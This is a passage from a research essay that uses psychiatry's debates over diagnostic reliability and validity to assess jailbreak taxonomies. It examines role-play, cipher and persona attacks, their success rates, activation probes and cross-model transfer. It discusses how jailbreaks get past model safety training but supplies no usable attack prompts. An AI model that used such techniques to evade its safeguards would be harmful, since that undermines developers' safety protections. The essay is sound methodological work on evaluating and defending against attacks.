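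The Houston figures fit this account. The mild brain injury group had 39 patients with two completed interviews, and at least one clinician diagnosed PTSD in 37 of them. Depression was also more common in this group than among the patients sampled for depression (27 of 39, compared with 28 of 57).

The same thing can happen with composite attacks if one coder records every technique and another records only the encoding. A low kappa for role-play would then be partly due to the lack of a rule for when to record a second technique, even if role-play is clearly defined.

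Differences in study design explain the drop in reliability from DSM-IV to DSM-5 better than the drop from DSM-III to DSM-5. As in the DSM-5 trials, most patients in the DSM-III trials had separate interviews and their clinicians worked in the usual way, yet the overall kappa was 0.66. Several other differences favoured DSM-III. Its hierarchy removed many second diagnoses, the clinicians picked their patients, and researchers combined rare diagnoses into broad groups, which are easier to agree on. Nobody has separated these effects, so some of the fall from DSM-III remains unexplained.

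### How much agreement is enough

The argument about standards began before the DSM-5 results were out. In January 2012, Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues published a commentary on what to expect. They wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 a cause for celebration. They called 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

They mainly argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. They found few studies in which two doctors examined the same patient separately, and agreement in those studies was modest. Kappa was 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia from the inside of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations. Even when doctors looked at the same X-ray or recording, values between 0.4 and 0.6 were more common than higher ones.

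They also argued that a low kappa can be informative when a disorder is rare. If 5% of patients have a disorder and kappa is 0.2, a patient who receives the diagnosis at one assessment has a 24% chance of receiving it again at a second, six times the 4% chance for other patients.

Spitzer, Janet Williams and Jean Endicott objected. Psychiatric researchers had long followed a standard from Fleiss that treated values below 0.4 as poor. The DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 with ordinary clinicians and separate interviews, so they thought at least 0.6 was achievable and anything lower was concerning. They also pointed out that the researchers who studied skin infections had themselves called the agreement in their study poor. Disagreement among psychiatrists is not harmless just because other doctors disagree as often. A harsher commentary in Psychiatric Times accused the DSM-5 team of going back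 more than 30 years to the days of DSM-II.

Kraemer and colleagues replied that the DSM-III figures were probably inflated, for the reasons already given, and that standards should reflect the reliability of diagnoses that doctors find useful. They thought the only serious disagreement was about kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, which they said might be acceptable for rare disorders.

Kraemer and colleagues seem right that the old figures were a poor standard for comparison, since a trial can easily overstate agreement if researchers select the patients and trust clinicians to work independently. But their defence of low kappas doesn't apply to depression, the most important case. Depression was common in the trials, at 19% to 37% of patients in the four adult centres that tested it. At Houston, a first diagnosis of depression made a second only about twice as likely, compared with six times as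 likely in their example.

The words used to describe kappas also changed. The commentary called kappas from 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable, while the papers reporting the results called them "questionable". Kupfer and Kraemer, writing for Psychiatric News at about the same time, called them "acceptable but low". The papers also called 0.40 to 0.59 "good", a range Spitzer and Fleiss would have considered unsatisfactory. Someone who read only the adjectives could conclude that diagnosis had become more reliable since 1974, even though several of the kappas had fallen.

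Both sides agreed that unreliable diagnoses cause harm. Kraemer told Psychiatric News that identifying risk factors and good treatments depends on the diagnosis. If a second clinician would not diagnose depression in half the patients in a drug trial, a drug that helps people with depression may look less effective than it is.

### What the criteria achieved

Explicit criteria gave psychiatrists in different countries a common set of definitions and gave researchers a way to describe whom they had studied. They also let two clinicians who disagreed find out why by comparing their lists of symptoms. Regier and colleagues credit the criteria with clearly improving clinical communication and making research more feasible. The kappas are weaker evidence of improvement, because no series of trials kept the same design while the criteria changed.

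Testing the criteria helped identify unreliable diagnoses. Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder sounded sensible and is often diagnosed in primary care, but specialists couldn't reliably separate it from depression or anxiety. According to Kupfer and Kraemer, the task force revised or withdrew every diagnosis whose reliability fell into the "unacceptable" range. It could do this only for the diagnoses it tested, and *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* notes that the DSM-5 trials covered a small selection of the manual.

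Publishing criteria does not ensure that clinicians use them. Boberg and colleagues sent 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries two written case histories each, from a set of nine. For each case, the doctors chose from a list of 30 diagnoses in the World Health Organization's ICD-10, which also has explicit criteria. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two doctors reading the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Psychiatrists agreed slightly more than trainees did (alpha of 0.50 versus 0.45), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

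Agreement varied widely between cases. Doctors chose bipolar disorder 94% of the time for one case and obsessive-compulsive disorder 92% of the time for another. But for a case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% of doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. ICD-10 gives schizophrenia precedence in such cases, but many doctors apparently noticed the prominent obsessive symptoms and did not apply this rule.

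The researchers did not tell the doctors to go through the criteria one by one, so the result reflects ordinary judgment more than the criteria. Four of the nine cases were from the schizophrenia spectrum, where the doctors disagreed most, so an easier set would have produced a higher alpha.

Standardizing the interview may help more than refining the definitions. HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026) reports on a review of 46 studies with 8,146 participants by Weiyi Xie and colleagues. Standardized interviews had an average kappa of 0.69 when researchers repeated them, higher than most of the DSM-5 figures. But the results varied widely between studies, and Chmielewski and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.47 with a standardized interview.

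Coders who label a saved jailbreak prompt all read the same text, so their agreement should be compared with psychiatric figures for shared recordings or written cases. Misuse investigations are closer to separate interviews, because two analysts investigating the same account may search different logs and find different evidence. If both analysts instead read one finished case file, their kappa would overstate how well they would have agreed after investigating separately.

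## What would make an attack category valid

Even if a better codebook led every coder to file the novel in cipher under encoding, encoding prompts might still have nothing in common beyond how they look. Evidence that they share more than that has to come from outside the category's definition, for example from how models respond to them. Psychiatrists call such evidence a validator.

### Content, predictive and construct validity

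*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes several ways to validate a psychological test. Its terms also apply to attack categories if we treat the coding rule as the test and the label as its result.

Content validity is how well a test's items represent the subject it is meant to cover. A test of encoding attacks that uses only Base64 has poor content validity, because attackers use many other codes. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar weakness in the harmful requests that Chu and colleagues used to compare jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often, over 80% of the time, with requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten requests in this category, was borderline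 for seven, and would clearly not break it for two, so the high success rate is weak evidence about safety.

Predictive validity is how well a label forecasts something researchers measure later, such as whether a prompt will work on next year's models. A label can have it even if no one knows why it predicts the outcome. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks cares only whether the score predicts something useful. Prompt length could have predictive validity too.

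Construct validity matters when a label is meant to reflect something we can't observe directly, such as anxiety in a person or competing objectives in a model. A coder who attributes a jailbreak to mismatched generalization is also inferring something of this kind, and no single outcome can show whether the inference is correct.

### Correlations and causes

To test such a claim, Cronbach and Meehl recommended stating a theory of how the hidden attribute relates to things people can observe, and then checking its predictions. They called the set of relations a nomological network. In their example, students' scores on a test correlate with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with career aims, anxiety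 becomes the better explanation.

The theory of mismatched generalization also predicts that encoded requests will work only on models that can read the code, and that they will work less often after developers add encoded requests to safety training. The extra training should have much less effect on role-play. If one of these predictions fails, the label may be wrong, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of either.

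Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, objected that this approach relies on correlation when validity depends on causation. In their account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because heat makes the mercury expand.

This condition is harder to meet for attack labels. A cipher in the text can cause a coder to choose the label "encoding", so the label can be valid for the prompt mechanism. But what happens inside the model can't influence a coder who sees only the prompt. The cipher causes the label and may separately cause the model to comply. On a strict reading of Borsboom and colleagues, a label assigned from the text alone therefore can't measure the model mechanism, however closely the two correlate. Doctors have an advantage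 because a disease causes the symptoms they observe. Coders could come closer to measuring the model mechanism by using evidence that it affects, such as whether the model still complies without the cipher.

Cronbach and Meehl's less strict approach would accept a text-based label as an indirect sign of the model mechanism if enough different predictions came true. Outsiders who can't inspect a company's model could use this approach, but it leaves more room for error. For example, if role-play prompts are usually long, their length could produce several of the correlations that a theory about personas predicts. Researchers would need to test long prompts without role-play, and short ones with it, before attributing the correlations to the persona.

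Few researchers do this kind of work even in psychology, where the idea began. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown because so few people have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice.

### Psychiatry's validators

In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, Robins and Guze (1970) proposed five steps for validating a diagnosis: describing the clinical picture, running laboratory studies, excluding other disorders, following patients over time, and studying their families. When they applied the steps to schizophrenia, follow-up and family studies separated patients with a good prognosis from those with a poor one. They concluded that the patients with a good prognosis had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia.

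Kendell and Jablensky (2003) pointed out in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* that these steps assume disorders are separate things. Robins and Guze took a raised rate of a disorder among patients' relatives as strong evidence of a valid diagnosis, but the same result could occur if the disorder were one end of a continuum. Tall people, for example, tend to have tall relatives, even though no gap in the range of human heights separates them from everyone else.

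Kendell and Jablensky therefore asked for evidence of a gap, or "zone of rarity". If a diagnosis rests on symptoms, few patients should have symptoms halfway between it and its neighbours, or between it and health. If it rests on something more fundamental, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, people with and without the condition should differ clearly at that level. A few intermediate cases don't make the diagnosis invalid. Some people have the extra chromosome in only some of their cells, but they are rare compared with those who have the full condition.

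Most attempts to find such gaps between psychiatric disorders had failed, although Kendell and Jablensky thought researchers had done too few suitable studies to settle the matter. By their standard, even schizophrenia could not yet be called valid.

Kendell and Jablensky thought a diagnosis that lacked validity could still have utility, which they defined as the practical information it gives about such things as likely outcome and response to treatment. For them, validity is all or nothing and the same everywhere, while utility comes in degrees and depends on the user. A diagnosis of schizophrenia, for example, may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a geneticist. Spitzer had used the two words almost interchangeably, which they thought gave merely useful diagnoses an unwarranted scientific standing.

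Combining two techniques is different from having no boundary between them, so composite attacks don't count against a category the way intermediate cases would. In Kendell and Jablensky's example, asthma and chronic bronchitis have different defining features, but doctors often diagnose both in one patient. A prompt with a persona and a cipher may be similar. It is evidence against a rule that allows only one label, but both techniques can still be valid categories. Gradual differences are a more serious threat to validity. If polite requests shade into emotional pressure with no gap between them, any boundary for "persuasion" will be partly arbitrary.

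To find a gap between two categories, researchers have to include cases that might fall between them. Kendell and Jablensky recommended sampling from a broader group than any one diagnosis, so that the data include patients who fit no category well. A benchmark with only clear examples of each technique can't show whether the techniques merge in real use. The MLCommons collection has this limitation because its designers set aside prompts with no dominant technique.

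### Categories that share a cause

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds does not require sharp boundaries. De Canson (2026) illustrates the account with horses in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*. Horses tend to have four legs, eat plants and live in social groups, but a horse that loses a leg is still a horse. Horses are a kind because these properties occur together for a reason, namely descent from other horses. In Boyd's version, an underlying mechanism keeps the properties together.

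De Canson applies this to disease. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage the insulation around nerve fibres. That process explains the symptoms, the lesions on brain scans, the response to drugs that suppress the immune system, and how the illness progresses. "Fever of unknown origin", by contrast, groups patients who share a symptom and perhaps nothing else. The equivalent in an attack taxonomy would be a leaf category called "other jailbreaks".

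Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2010), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, favour the same model for psychiatry, with disorders as fuzzy groups that have typical and marginal members. They contrast it with "practical kinds", which people define for their usefulness without requiring a shared cause. They think the DSM implicitly treats disorders as practical kinds. Most attack types are now practical kinds too. To be more than that, a type would need a process inside models that explains why its attacks work on the same models, fail against the same defences, and produce similar answers.

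The relevant cause is the one operating in the case itself. Smoking can lead to lung cancer in one person and heart disease in another, and de Canson notes that this shared history does not make them one disease. Taxonomies with a category for optimization-based attacks (prompts found by automated search) also group attacks by shared history. The same search program might find one prompt that works the way persona attacks do and another that works the way encoded prompts do.

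Critics reply that some kinds have no mechanism that keeps their properties together. Gold, for example, is a kind simply because its atoms have 79 protons. Some philosophers therefore require only that a kind's properties reliably occur together. Researchers could check whether attack types meet this weaker requirement without looking inside a model. But if they don't know what keeps the properties together, they can't predict when a change in safety training will separate them.

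### The argument for reliability first

The argument behind DSM-III assumes that research cannot progress with unreliable labels, that explicit criteria make labels more reliable, and that research using the more reliable labels will then correct the categories. If all three assumptions hold, it makes sense to secure agreement first and leave validity for later, as MLCommons has done with its placement rules.

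The first premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take two equally common types of attack, with true success rates of 60% and 20%, and suppose coders swap 20% of the labels at random. Each labelled group is then a mixture:

Stronger type: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

Weaker type: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%

The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24, and a researcher would need about three times as many prompts to detect it with the same confidence. Two coders who made such errors independently would agree on 68% of prompts, for a kappa of 0.36.

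A standard formula, the correction for attenuation, describes the same loss for correlations:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_x × R_y)

R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the two measurements, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the labels have a reliability of 0.36. If the judge of success makes no mistakes, the observed correlation between type and success is 0.6 (√0.36) times the true correlation. The gap in success rates shrank by the same factor.

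The formula works for numerical scores, such as ratings of harm, and for two categories. It doesn't apply directly to a taxonomy with seventeen leaves, which has no single correlation to correct. It also assumes that errors are random, meaning unrelated to the true values, to each other and to the outcome.

Mislabeling shrinks the observed difference in success rates more when one type is rare. If the stronger type makes up only 10% of prompts and coders still mislabel 20% of each type, the observed success rates are about 32% and 21%, because most of the prompts labeled as the stronger type don't belong there.

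Errors in classifying composite attacks are probably systematic, and systematic errors can reverse the difference between two techniques, not just shrink it. In the earlier example, whether role-play or encoding looked more dangerous depended on which of the two types all the composites were filed under. Randomly swapping 20% of the labels would not reverse the ranking on average.

Mistakes in judging success add to mistakes in labelling. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula with the same form as the calculation above:

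observed success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other. The observed rates of two attack types could differ for the same reason. Attacks that add nonsense strings to a prompt may produce confused answers, which some judges mistake for compliance.

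Unreliable labels make real differences harder to find, and systematic errors can create false ones. That is a good reason to improve agreement, but it doesn't show that validation has to wait until labels are reliable. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the study of temperature began with people's sense of touch, a poor instrument. People believed early thermometers because they roughly agreed with touch, and thermometers later replaced touch as the standard. Researchers could likewise begin with rough attack labels and revise them as they learn how models respond.

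The evidence for the second premise is mixed, as the DSM field trials showed. Explicit criteria can also create new problems. Hyman (2010), in *The diagnosis of mental disorders*, argues that psychiatrists concentrated on reliability when they understood too little about mental disorders to define them validly. In a later essay, *Psychiatric diagnosis*, Hyman gives the example of schizophrenia, which psychiatrists understood to be a chronic illness. "Chronic" was too vague for a criterion, so the DSM required six months of illness. This made another diagnosis necessary, schizophreniform disorder, for patients who had been ill for less time, and the DSM later treated it as a separate disorder.

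### Whether research corrects the categories

The third premise is the weakest. Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 1996 to 2001, blames reification, which means treating a category as a real thing because it has a name and an official definition. Many funders and journals required researchers to use DSM diagnoses or the similar ones in ICD-10 so that studies from different places would be comparable. According to Hyman, researchers therefore mostly studied groups that expert committees had devised in the 1970s, and learned little that could lead to more than adjustments to those groups.

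Kendell and Jablensky describe similar pressure from editors and funders. They distinguish three demands: that researchers define their subjects explicitly, define them by a pattern of symptoms, and use a particular definition, usually the official one. Only the first applies to all research, because other researchers must be able to repeat the work. A drug trial may reasonably recruit patients by diagnosis, but a study of causes may do better to recruit everyone with a particular symptom or an unusual result on a cognitive test, whatever their diagnosis. NIMH has since stopped using the DSM as a basis for grant applications.

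Fixed criteria plausibly steered research, and Hyman was well placed to observe this, but these accounts don't show what researchers would have discovered with more freedom. There is also counterevidence from genetic studies, which by 2015 had examined nearly 50,000 people with schizophrenia. Hyman reports that about 70% of the common genetic variants involved were shared between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and about 20% between schizophrenia and autism. These studies grouped people by existing diagnoses and still found that the diagnoses overlapped. Research that uses imperfect categories can therefore expose their faults, although in this case it took very large samples and comparisons between disorders.

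Finding a fault in a set of categories doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. Robins and Guze had expected symptoms, family studies, follow-up and laboratory tests to identify the same disorders. Hyman writes that these kinds of evidence have not agreed for the disorders in the DSM, and he doubts that revising the same categories again will fix this.

In Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo make a harsher version of the complaint. They say that researchers had identified 14 valid diagnoses before DSM-III, and that DSM-III expanded these to 292. Its developers had argued that clear definitions would let later studies improve the other diagnoses, but the leaders of the next two editions declined to make major changes. Ghaemi and Ruffalo conclude that "reliability has not led to validity", and that the committee planning the next DSM is still neglecting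 the problem.

They go too far in calling the other 278 diagnoses invalid, since many had not passed a test but hadn't failed one. But their complaint about the lack of correction is hard to dismiss, and some defenders of diagnosis share it. Ruffalo has also defended psychiatric diagnosis, and *Psychiatric Times*' "Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis" concedes that the DSM's categories have serious problems.

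Before Ghaemi and Ruffalo's article appeared, the planning committee had accepted that the manual's disorders are not natural kinds, but argued that clinicians need diagnoses before anyone discovers the valid boundaries (Psychiatry at the Margins, *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM*, 2026). This is a reasonable defence of the categories' utility. The committee also proposes regular updates with transparent criteria for reviewing changes. Those updates could supply the missing correction, but only if poor evidence of validity is a reason to change or remove a diagnosis.

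The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, who wrote that account, suggests that the manual should also indicate how well researchers have validated each diagnosis. Well-studied and barely studied disorders now appear side by side as if they had equal support. Adding the same information to each leaf of an attack taxonomy would take little work.

A taxonomy would also need studies that could show a leaf category to be wrong. If a benchmark uses prompts written to fit each leaf and reports success rates by leaf, its results will fill in the taxonomy without testing it. The MLCommons practice of tightening definitions before splitting or merging categories adds to this risk. It keeps a taxonomy stable, but it can also keep a bad category in place despite evidence against it.

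### Tests for attack types

Psychiatry's validators suggest four tests for attack types, although the parallels are loose:

| Test | Similar evidence in psychiatry | Result that would support a type |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model mechanism | Laboratory studies | Blocking one internal process stops most attacks of this type and few others |
| Shared response to a defence | Response to treatment | A defence built against some attacks of this type also stops the rest, and does less against other types |
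| Transfer across models | Family studies | Models that are weak against one attack of this type are weak against the others |
| Prediction of new cases | Follow-up studies | The type predicts how newly discovered attacks will behave |

The test of a shared model mechanism most directly addresses Borsboom and colleagues' question of cause. If a model shows similar internal activity whenever it reads a role-play prompt, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the model stops complying, because the similarity may only reflect words such as "character" and "story". They should also test role-play prompts that make harmless requests, to check that the change hasn't simply damaged the model's ability to play a role.

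A defence can test whether an attack category is valid only if it works better against some attacks than others. If a filter halves the success rate of every attack, it gives no reason to separate encoding from role-play. If developers build a filter using three ciphers, and it also stops a fourth cipher but has no effect on role-play, that would support treating ciphers as a category. The filter might still be detecting strange-looking text, so researchers should also test it on harmless encoded messages and on codes that look like ordinary prose.

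If encoding is a real type of attack, a model's weakness to one code should predict its weakness to another code better than it predicts weakness to role-play. Evidence of transfer has to show this pattern, not just success on several models. Researchers also have to account for ability, since a model that can't read either code will resist both regardless of its safety training. They need models from different developers too, because similar training may give models the same weaknesses.

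To test whether categories predict an attack's success, researchers should fix the taxonomy and then wait for new attacks. Coders would label each one before seeing any results, and the researchers would use the label to predict which models and defences the attack would get past. Cronbach and Meehl treat untried cases in a similar way. If a supposed member of a group behaves differently from the others, or an outsider behaves like them, the group's definition may need to change. The categories should also predict success better than simpler measures, such as prompt length or how often the same request succeeds without the attack.

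The last three tests depend on success rates, so every type needs the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one attack method appeared to succeed 89% of the time and another 31%. Its researchers had sampled 392 responses to each request for the first method and picked the most promising, but sampled only one response for the second. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and got at least one success for 83% of them. That is close to the 88% that the best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study scored on the same model, though the two studies used different judges.

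A type could pass some of these tests and fail others. Ghaemi and Ruffalo argue that no single validator makes a diagnosis valid, and that confidence in it should grow as more validators support it. The same rule seems sensible for attacks, but it doesn't settle which grouping to use when the tests support different ones. For example, a filter might stop all ciphers even if models comply with them for several unrelated reasons. "Cipher" would then be a useful category for the developer who maintains the filter, but a poor one for a researcher trying to explain why safety training fails.

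## Whether attack categories match mechanisms inside models

MLCommons calls its taxonomy "mechanism-first", meaning that it sorts jailbreaks by how they work. But coders classify prompts by features of their text, and Maple and colleagues tested models without access to their internals. The categories therefore describe the techniques used in prompts, and prompts in the same category may not work through the same mechanism inside a model. Two role-play prompts could make a model comply for different reasons, and a role-play prompt and a cipher could work for the same reason.

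The seven attack types in Xu, Hu and colleagues' *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* mix several criteria and have the same problem. The type for model weaknesses, for example, includes ciphers, foreign languages and pictures made of letters. These look nothing alike, so grouping them makes sense only if models fail on them for similar reasons.

### What success rates can show

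In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and wrappers produced unsafe responses about a third of the time, while encodings, direct overrides and perturbations did so 12% to 15% of the time, little more often than plain requests. This gap does not show that role-play works by a different mechanism from encoding. If different rates implied different mechanisms, then similar rates would imply that encodings, overrides and perturbations share a mechanism, and few people would accept that.

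The rates also come from very few attacks. Maple and colleagues dropped the only content-framing attack because of a problem with their automated evaluator. That left eleven attacks in seven categories, so at least three categories contain only one attack. The team also used the settings that made each attack most successful in trial runs, so a category's rate partly reflects how well its one or two attacks could be tuned.

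The evaluator's errors alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose role-play and encoding attacks both actually succeed 10% of the time, and the evaluator catches 83.6% of unsafe responses, its published rate. If it wrongly flags 30% of safe responses to role-play but only 5% of safe responses to encodings (both figures invented), the reported success rates will be 35.4% and 12.9%, close to the real results. Maple and colleagues did not publish error rates by category, so nobody outside the project can check how much of the gap is due to the evaluator.

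A low rate of unsafe responses also has several possible explanations. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have failed to interpret the altered prompts, detected that they looked like jailbreaks, or given unsafe answers in a code that the evaluator could not read. These explanations involve quite different processes, and Maple and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between them.

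### Predicting success from a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could use activations to predict a jailbreak's success before the model wrote anything.

They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report a dataset of 10,800 attempts. (35 times 300 is 10,500, so the other 300 may be the requests with no attack applied.) They sent the prompts to five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and used an automated grader to judge which attempts succeeded. The median attack worked 2% to 26% of the time, depending on the model.

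Kirch and colleagues then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the activations at the end of each prompt whether the attack would succeed. On new prompts that used attacks seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Chance was 50%, because the researchers had balanced successes and failures.

The harder test used attacks that the probes had never seen. The researchers took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine, and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. For four of the models, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, at 74% to 79%. (The averages seem to include a control run in which nothing was left out, so the true figures are probably a little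 lower.)

This is good evidence against there being one simple signal of jailbreak success that a probe could learn from some attacks and detect in all the others. It is less clear what the probes did learn. Suppose one attack works on 85 of 100 prompts and another on 15 of 100. A probe that only recognised which attack was used could predict success or failure correctly 85% of the time without learning why either attack works. It would have no basis for predicting whether a third attack would work.

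Kirch and colleagues partly address this worry. When they altered the models' activations in line with what the probes had learned, compliance with plain harmful requests changed in the predicted direction. The probes had therefore learned something that affects compliance, not just which attack was used.

The low accuracy on unseen attacks could also be partly a calibration problem. No attack worked on Llama 3.2 3B more than 14% of the time. If the test sets contained all 300 prompts for each attack, as the published sample sizes suggest, a probe that always predicted failure would have scored at least 86%. The actual probes averaged 55% to 64%, so they must have predicted success far too often. A probe can make that mistake and still rank the prompts correctly if an unfamiliar attack raises all its scores, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probes lacked the signal or had a badly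 placed threshold.

The bigger problem for taxonomies is that Kirch and colleagues held out individual attacks rather than whole families, although their abstract calls transfer "attack-family-specific". To test whether persona attacks form a family, researchers would need to train one probe on data that includes other persona attacks and another on data that includes none, then test both on the same unseen persona attack. If the first probe did much better, that would support treating persona attacks as a family. The study shows that attacks differ inside the model, but not that these differences match any taxonomy's categories. Kirch and colleagues also accept that a universal signal may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

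### Evidence for a common pattern

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), an earlier study that first appeared in 2024, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It summarised how each type of jailbreak changes a model's activations as a single direction, then compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. All the similarities were positive, and most were between 0.4 and 0.6.

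Ball and colleagues also used the direction from one type of jailbreak to counteract other types, and it often worked. In Qwen 14B, directions from every type made the model consistently refuse prompts that had previously succeeded. They conclude that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

Ball and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks weaken a signal that represents how harmful a request is. Effective attacks usually weakened it more than less effective ones did. But in a summary of the work, they mention that an attack written in the style of Wikipedia was effective without weakening the signal as much. This exception is not obscure, since the same style of attack was the most successful one on Gemma 7B in Kirch's study.

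The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Directions for different attack types would have a similarity of 0.5 if half of each direction's squared length came from a part common to all types and half from a part of its own. A correction based on one type could then work on the others through the common part, while a probe trained on some attacks could make errors on others because of the parts that are new. Ball and colleagues themselves found that the directions cluster by meaning, with groups for personas, fictional settings and changes of style.

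More recent work suggests that attacks differ early on and become more alike later. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tracked two signals, one for whether a request is harmful and one for refusing it. They compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B while the model read the prompt and again while it wrote its answer:

| Attack | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Both signals while answering |
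|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The three attacks got past the model in different ways, but once it was producing harmful text, the persona and rewording attacks looked much like any other harmful exchange. By then, the refusal signal was too late to change the answer. The pattern was similar in a Qwen model.

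Chua and colleagues say that "distinct attack classes" occupy separate regions, but they tested only one attack from each class, so their results don't show whether all personas suppress refusal and leave the harm signal unchanged, or only the one they tested. A second persona and a second code attack would have been more informative than a fourth class.

Xu and colleagues found a similar change across the series of layers a model uses to process text. In an early layer, successful jailbreak prompts formed a separate cluster for each attack method. In a deep layer, they were all in one region, well away from harmless prompts. A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore conclude either that jailbreaks are many different things or that they are all the same, depending on the layer.

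Both conclusions can be true, but neither supports the categories in current taxonomies. The early clusters matched individual attack methods rather than types of attack, and they may partly reflect wording, since prompts made by the same method share a lot of text. The common region later on gives no reason to divide jailbreaks into types.

### A grid for testing types

Transfer tests can show where the boundaries between types should go. Suppose that researchers take two persona attacks and two ciphers, build a defence against each, and record the percentage of successful attacks of each other kind that it stops. These results are invented:

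| Defence built against | Persona A | Persona B | Cipher A | Cipher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | – | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Persona B | 80 | – | 10 | 20 |
| Cipher A | 10 | 20 | – | 75 |
| Cipher B | 20 | 10 | 75 | – |

The four scores within a type average 75, and the eight scores between types average 15. These averages would support treating personas and ciphers as two types, because a defense against one member of a type mostly works against the other.

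Any other pattern would count against the types:

| Average within types | Average between types | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 70 | One weakness behind all four attacks, or a defence that blocks almost anything unusual |
| 15 | 10 | Four separate weaknesses |
| 15 | 45 | Real groups, but with the boundary in the wrong place |

The last row could occur if persona A matched cipher A and persona B matched cipher B, since half of the scores between types would then be high. The averages can also hide a mixed result, such as two personas that behave alike and two ciphers that don't, which would support the persona type but not the cipher type.

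Researchers could fill the same grid with probe accuracy, or with the correlation between two attacks' success rates across models, instead of scores from defences. The grid needs at least two attacks per type, and would need several to be convincing.

### Do attacks of one type defeat the same models?

Angell and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, studied 33 attacks on 20 open models. They found that a jailbreak was more likely to carry over from one model to another if it was strong on the first model and if the two models processed harmless text in similar ways. Training some models to imitate others' answers to harmless requests made the models more alike internally, and more jailbreaks then carried over, which suggests that the similarity helps cause transfer.

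Angell and colleagues also report that persona-style jailbreaks transferred between models far more often than ciphers. They suggest that prompts in ordinary language exploit something many models have in common, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. This difference between the groups doesn't show that the jailbreaks within either group share a mechanism. If ciphers depend on quirks, a model's weakness to one cipher may only weakly predict its weakness to another, and "cipher" would be a poor type by the test in the grid. Some of the difference in transfer may also depend on which models can read the ciphers.

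Xu and colleagues measured transfer for individual attacks, by writing prompts against one model and trying them on others. Within several of their types, the results differ widely:

| Type | Share of prompts that worked on another model |
|---|---|
| Written by another language model | 28.4%, 30.0% |
| Shuffled text | 4.1%, 22.9% |
| Model weaknesses | 3.7% (cipher), 19.2% (foreign languages) |
| Human-designed strategies | 11.4%, 18.0%, 32.3%, 35.8% |

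Only the first type, which is defined by the attacker's tools, is consistent. One might have expected a definition based on tools to be the least informative about what happens inside the target model.

Xu and colleagues didn't test whether attacks of one type defeat the same models, but they published success rates for 13 attacks on ten models, which is enough for a rough calculation. The correlation between two attacks' success rates across models shows whether the models most vulnerable to one are also the most vulnerable to the other. It averages 0.47 for the nine pairs of attacks from the same type and 0.52 for the 69 pairs from different types.

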